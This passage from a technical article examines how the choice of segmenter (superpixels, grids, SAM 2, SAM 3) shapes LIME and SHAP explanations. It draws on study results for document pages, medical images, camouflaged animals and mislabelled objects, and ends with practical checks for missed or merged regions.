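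They tried two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, and compared them with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text, a plain grid, and combinations of the boxes and grid. LIME hid regions by painting them black. *Consistency* is the correlation between the rankings from repeated runs of LIME on the same page, where 1 means the same order every time. *Fit* is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that LIME's linear model reproduces.

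| Regions | Consistency | Fit | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
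| Text boxes, rest of page in a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The most consistent explanations came from the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the page's content, so one cell might contain half a table and part of a logo. The grid has only 16 regions, so LIME can estimate each region's weight from many altered copies of the page, and repeated runs agree. Across the study, consistency fell as the number of regions rose. A stable ranking therefore shows that LIME's random sampling had little effect, but it doesn't show that the regions are meaningful. It also doesn't guarantee a good fit, since SLIC was far more consistent than Quickshift but fitted worse.

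The text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, though the comparison is probably uneven. When only the boxes are regions, LIME seems to leave the rest of the page visible, whereas with superpixels or grids it can black out the whole page. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. A mostly black page looks nothing like the training scans, so some of the text boxes' advantage may come from never hiding the rest of the page.

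The study also looked for a known shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that gives away the category. Earlier research it cites found that classifiers relied on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. The researchers examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so someone reading the SLIC explanations would have missed the shortcut.

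The researchers explain that SLIC merges the small code with the surrounding page, which dilutes the code's importance. This can't be the whole reason, because a superpixel containing the entire code should still get its full weight in LIME, since hiding it hides the code. Splitting the code between superpixels would weaken the explanation more, and SLIC did this in one of the paper's examples. SLIC also creates many more regions, which makes each weight noisier. The count is also biased towards text boxes, because the researchers chose the 15 pages on which text boxes had ranked the code first, so SLIC could at best have matched them.

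None of the tests used SAM. The results are good evidence that LIME needs regions suited to the page, but they don't show whether SAM would mask the code separately, mask the block of text around it, or outline the whole sheet.

### Tumours, polyps and hidden animals

Tests on medical images showed SAM's limits soon after its release. In 2023, Kellener and colleagues, whose malaria scores appeared earlier, first tried SAM without prompts. On brain scans with visible tumours, it outlined only part of the tumour or missed it, and in one example it outlined other parts of the brain instead. On images of single blood cells, it tended to outline the whole cell instead of the infected part. Raising the contrast fixed this for one simple cell but failed on a more complicated one. They also tried using CLIP to pick out the relevant masks, but it labelled them unreliably. They ended up using hand-drawn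 boxes, which worked much better.

SAM 2 still segments camouflaged animals poorly when it isn't given their locations. *Evaluation Study on SAM 2 for Class-agnostic Instance-level Segmentation* (2024) reports that its precision on photographs of these animals was 10.6 out of 100 in automatic mode and 68.8 with a box around each animal. *When SAM2 Meets Video Camouflaged Object Segmentation* (2024) shows the automatic mode masking part of one hidden animal and missing others completely.

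SAM 3 can find objects by name, but it often fails with medical names. In *Medical SAM3*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave it only the target's name and measured the Dice score on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 54.0 on ten collections, including ultrasound scans and tissue slides. On seven others it was 11.9, and on both collections of bowel polyps it was 0.0. After the researchers trained all of SAM 3's parameters on 33 medical collections, the average rose to 73.9 on those seven, none of which had been used in training.

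Jiang and colleagues describe two failures, nearly empty masks and masks that cover a large part of the image. Whatever the classifier used, an explanation would give "polyp" almost no credit if its mask were nearly empty, and nearly all the credit if the mask covered most of the image.

Other studies also found that text prompts are SAM 3's weak point. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned nothing for "iris" or "sclera" (the white of the eye). On average, text prompts did about ten times worse than visual prompts. *More than Segmentation* (2025) found that SAM 3 was generally better than earlier versions on surgical images when given points or boxes, but poor when given text. In *MedSAM3* (2025), SAM 3 performed nearly as well as conventional medical segmenters, and sometimes better, when a box was added to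 the text prompt.

*Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) reports that SAM 3 outperforms SAM 2 on most medical tasks. The eye study is an exception, since SAM 2 did better there even with visual prompts.

Boxes are no help in finding a shortcut that nobody suspects, because somebody has to know where to draw them.

SAM 3 can also fail to find something even when it has information about it. On COD10K, a collection of camouflaged animals, Wu and colleagues found that SAM 3 accepted the phrase "camouflaged object" for 2% of photographs, but accepted the animal's name for 67%. The cause was a low presence score, which lowers the score of every candidate region. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the average IoU between the final masks for "camouflaged object" and the animals rose from 0.010 to 0.469.

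Averaged over several tests, SAM 3 as released correctly returned nothing for 99.6% of absent things, but for only 22.4% with the presence score fixed at 1. A researcher who fixes the score at 1 to avoid missing regions will get many regions for things that aren't there. Wu and colleagues trained UNVEIL, an addition to SAM 3 that responds to 98.8% of the things present and correctly rejects 84.7% of the absent ones. SAM 3.1 has almost the same acceptance rates as SAM 3, so the update doesn't solve the problem.

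### A good outline under the wrong name

When SAM 3 goes wrong on ordinary scenes, it often outlines the object well but labels it incorrectly. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a cushion that SAM 3 outlined with an IoU of 93.2% but labelled "pillow". They ran SAM 3 with every category name in three collections and counted an object as failed if fewer than half of its pixels got the right label. SAM 3 failed on 40% of objects in everyday scenes, 41% in street scenes and 57% in aerial photographs. In a typical failure, nearly the whole object had the wrong label or none.

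Zhu and colleagues then corrected one part of the output at a time. Correcting only the names of SAM 3's regions raised its average IoU on everyday scenes by 47.2 points. Replacing the regions with perfect ones while keeping SAM 3's category scores gave a worse result than SAM 3's original output.

These failure rates come from a hard test, in which the same pixels could be labeled "cushion" or "pillow". Confusing those two would rarely make an explanation misleading. But the failures also include objects that SAM 3 left out because its confidence was too low, such as a vehicle in plain view. An explanation would then give that vehicle no credit.

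*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested more directly whether segmenters that work from names recognize what they segment. Its benchmark, CAFE, contains 2,146 edited photographs in which the object keeps its place and shape but something else about it changes. Each photograph comes with a correct name and a misleading one. Three people reviewed each edit, and at least two had to approve it. The table shows how often SAM 3 returned a confident mask for the misleading name.

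| What changed | Example | Correct name | Misleading name | SAM 3 accepts the misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A suitcase with a giraffe pattern | suitcase | giraffe | 10.3% |
| Surroundings | A teddy bear in the snow | teddy bear | polar bear | 7.9% |
| Material | An airplane made of cloud | cloud | real airplane | 66.3% |

In 37.8% of the material edits, SAM 3 failed to find the object under its correct name but outlined it under the misleading one. Across all the photographs, the rate was 21.2%, and the mask nearly always lay on the edited object. Liang and colleagues conclude that an accurate mask does not prove that the model has understood the name.

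The material edits are a harsh test of that, partly because SAM 3 may respond to "airplane" and give little weight to "real". The other two rows are more relevant to explanations, and SAM 3 did fairly well on them. Its errors could still hide a classifier's shortcut. Suppose a classifier relies on surface patterns and labels the suitcase "giraffe". A user then prompts SAM 3 with "giraffe" to check whether the heatmap lies on the animal. If SAM 3 makes the same mistake and outlines the suitcase, the user will get a high match score and a false explanation that the classifier relied on the giraffe.

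A second model can catch some of these errors. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 use SAM 3 as a tool and verify the results, acceptance of misleading names fell to 29.2% for changed materials and 13.5% overall, but it rose from 7.9% to 12.0% for changed surroundings.

### Checking how much depends on the segmenter

The most general check is to repeat the explanation with a different segmenter or different settings, keeping the image, the model and the attribution method the same. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, did this for a classifier that identifies malaria-infected blood cells. For 85 cells the classifier had labelled correctly, they compared the region LIME ranked first with the spot a person had marked as the sign of infection. The average overlap was 0.52 for Quickshift with its usual settings, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's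 algorithm, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for a version of Watershed. Adjusting Quickshift's settings alone raised its overlap to 0.89, so settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

Schallner and colleagues adjusted the algorithms to maximise this overlap. In an audit, doing so could hide a classifier's reliance on something else, such as a stain at the edge of the slide. It is safer to choose the settings before looking at any explanations and report how much the result varies.

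Different segmenters return different regions, so their rankings can't be compared row by row. Instead, you can give every pixel the score of its segment and compare the resulting images, or test a single claim, such as "the water has more credit than the boat", under every segmentation. Agreement between SAM 2 and SAM 3 shouldn't count as independent evidence, because Carion and colleagues used SAM 2 to propose masks for the first round of SAM 3's training data. A superpixel algorithm or a plain grid is a better check, since it is unlikely to fail in the same places.

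Software can handle missed regions by keeping a *remainder region* of every pixel that no mask covers. LIME or SHAP then hides and scores it like any other segment. If the segmenter misses the water in the sailing boat example, the remainder region gets the water's Shapley value of 0.45, and the reader can see that the segmenter missed something important. DSEG-LIME instead attaches uncovered pixels to the nearest segment, which would probably credit some of that value to the boat. But a remainder region can cover most of a picture, and the document study suggests that painting such a large area black can disrupt the classifier, so the fill needs the controls described for deletion tests.

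With an existing attribution map, the equivalent check is to report how much of the attribution falls outside all the masks. If $U$ is the set of pixels that at least one mask covers, then

$$\text{outside share} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin U} |A_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |A_i|}$$

In the tiny photograph with the water missed, the outside share is 49%, which is a clear reason to doubt that the boat has 78% of the credit. Like other shares, it should be compared with the area it covers, here 70% of the picture. A blurry map also spills over the edges of correct masks, so it helps to check whether the outside attribution forms a thin rim around objects or a separate patch.

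Both of these checks detect only missed regions. For merged regions, a researcher can cut the top-ranked segment into a few squares and score each separately. In a "boat and water" segment, this would show whether the credit belongs to the hull or the waves. For split regions, a researcher can hide the pieces together. Hiding all five pieces of water at once would show their joint effect.

A segmenter can miss an object because of how the prompt is worded. On photographs of transparent objects, Wu and colleagues found that SAM 3 returned a result for "glass" on 93% of the images but for "see-through object" on only 1%, so anyone who gets an empty result should try another wording before concluding that the object is absent. It is just as useful to try a rival name, because if "giraffe" and "suitcase" return the same mask, a person has to look at the photograph and decide what the object is.
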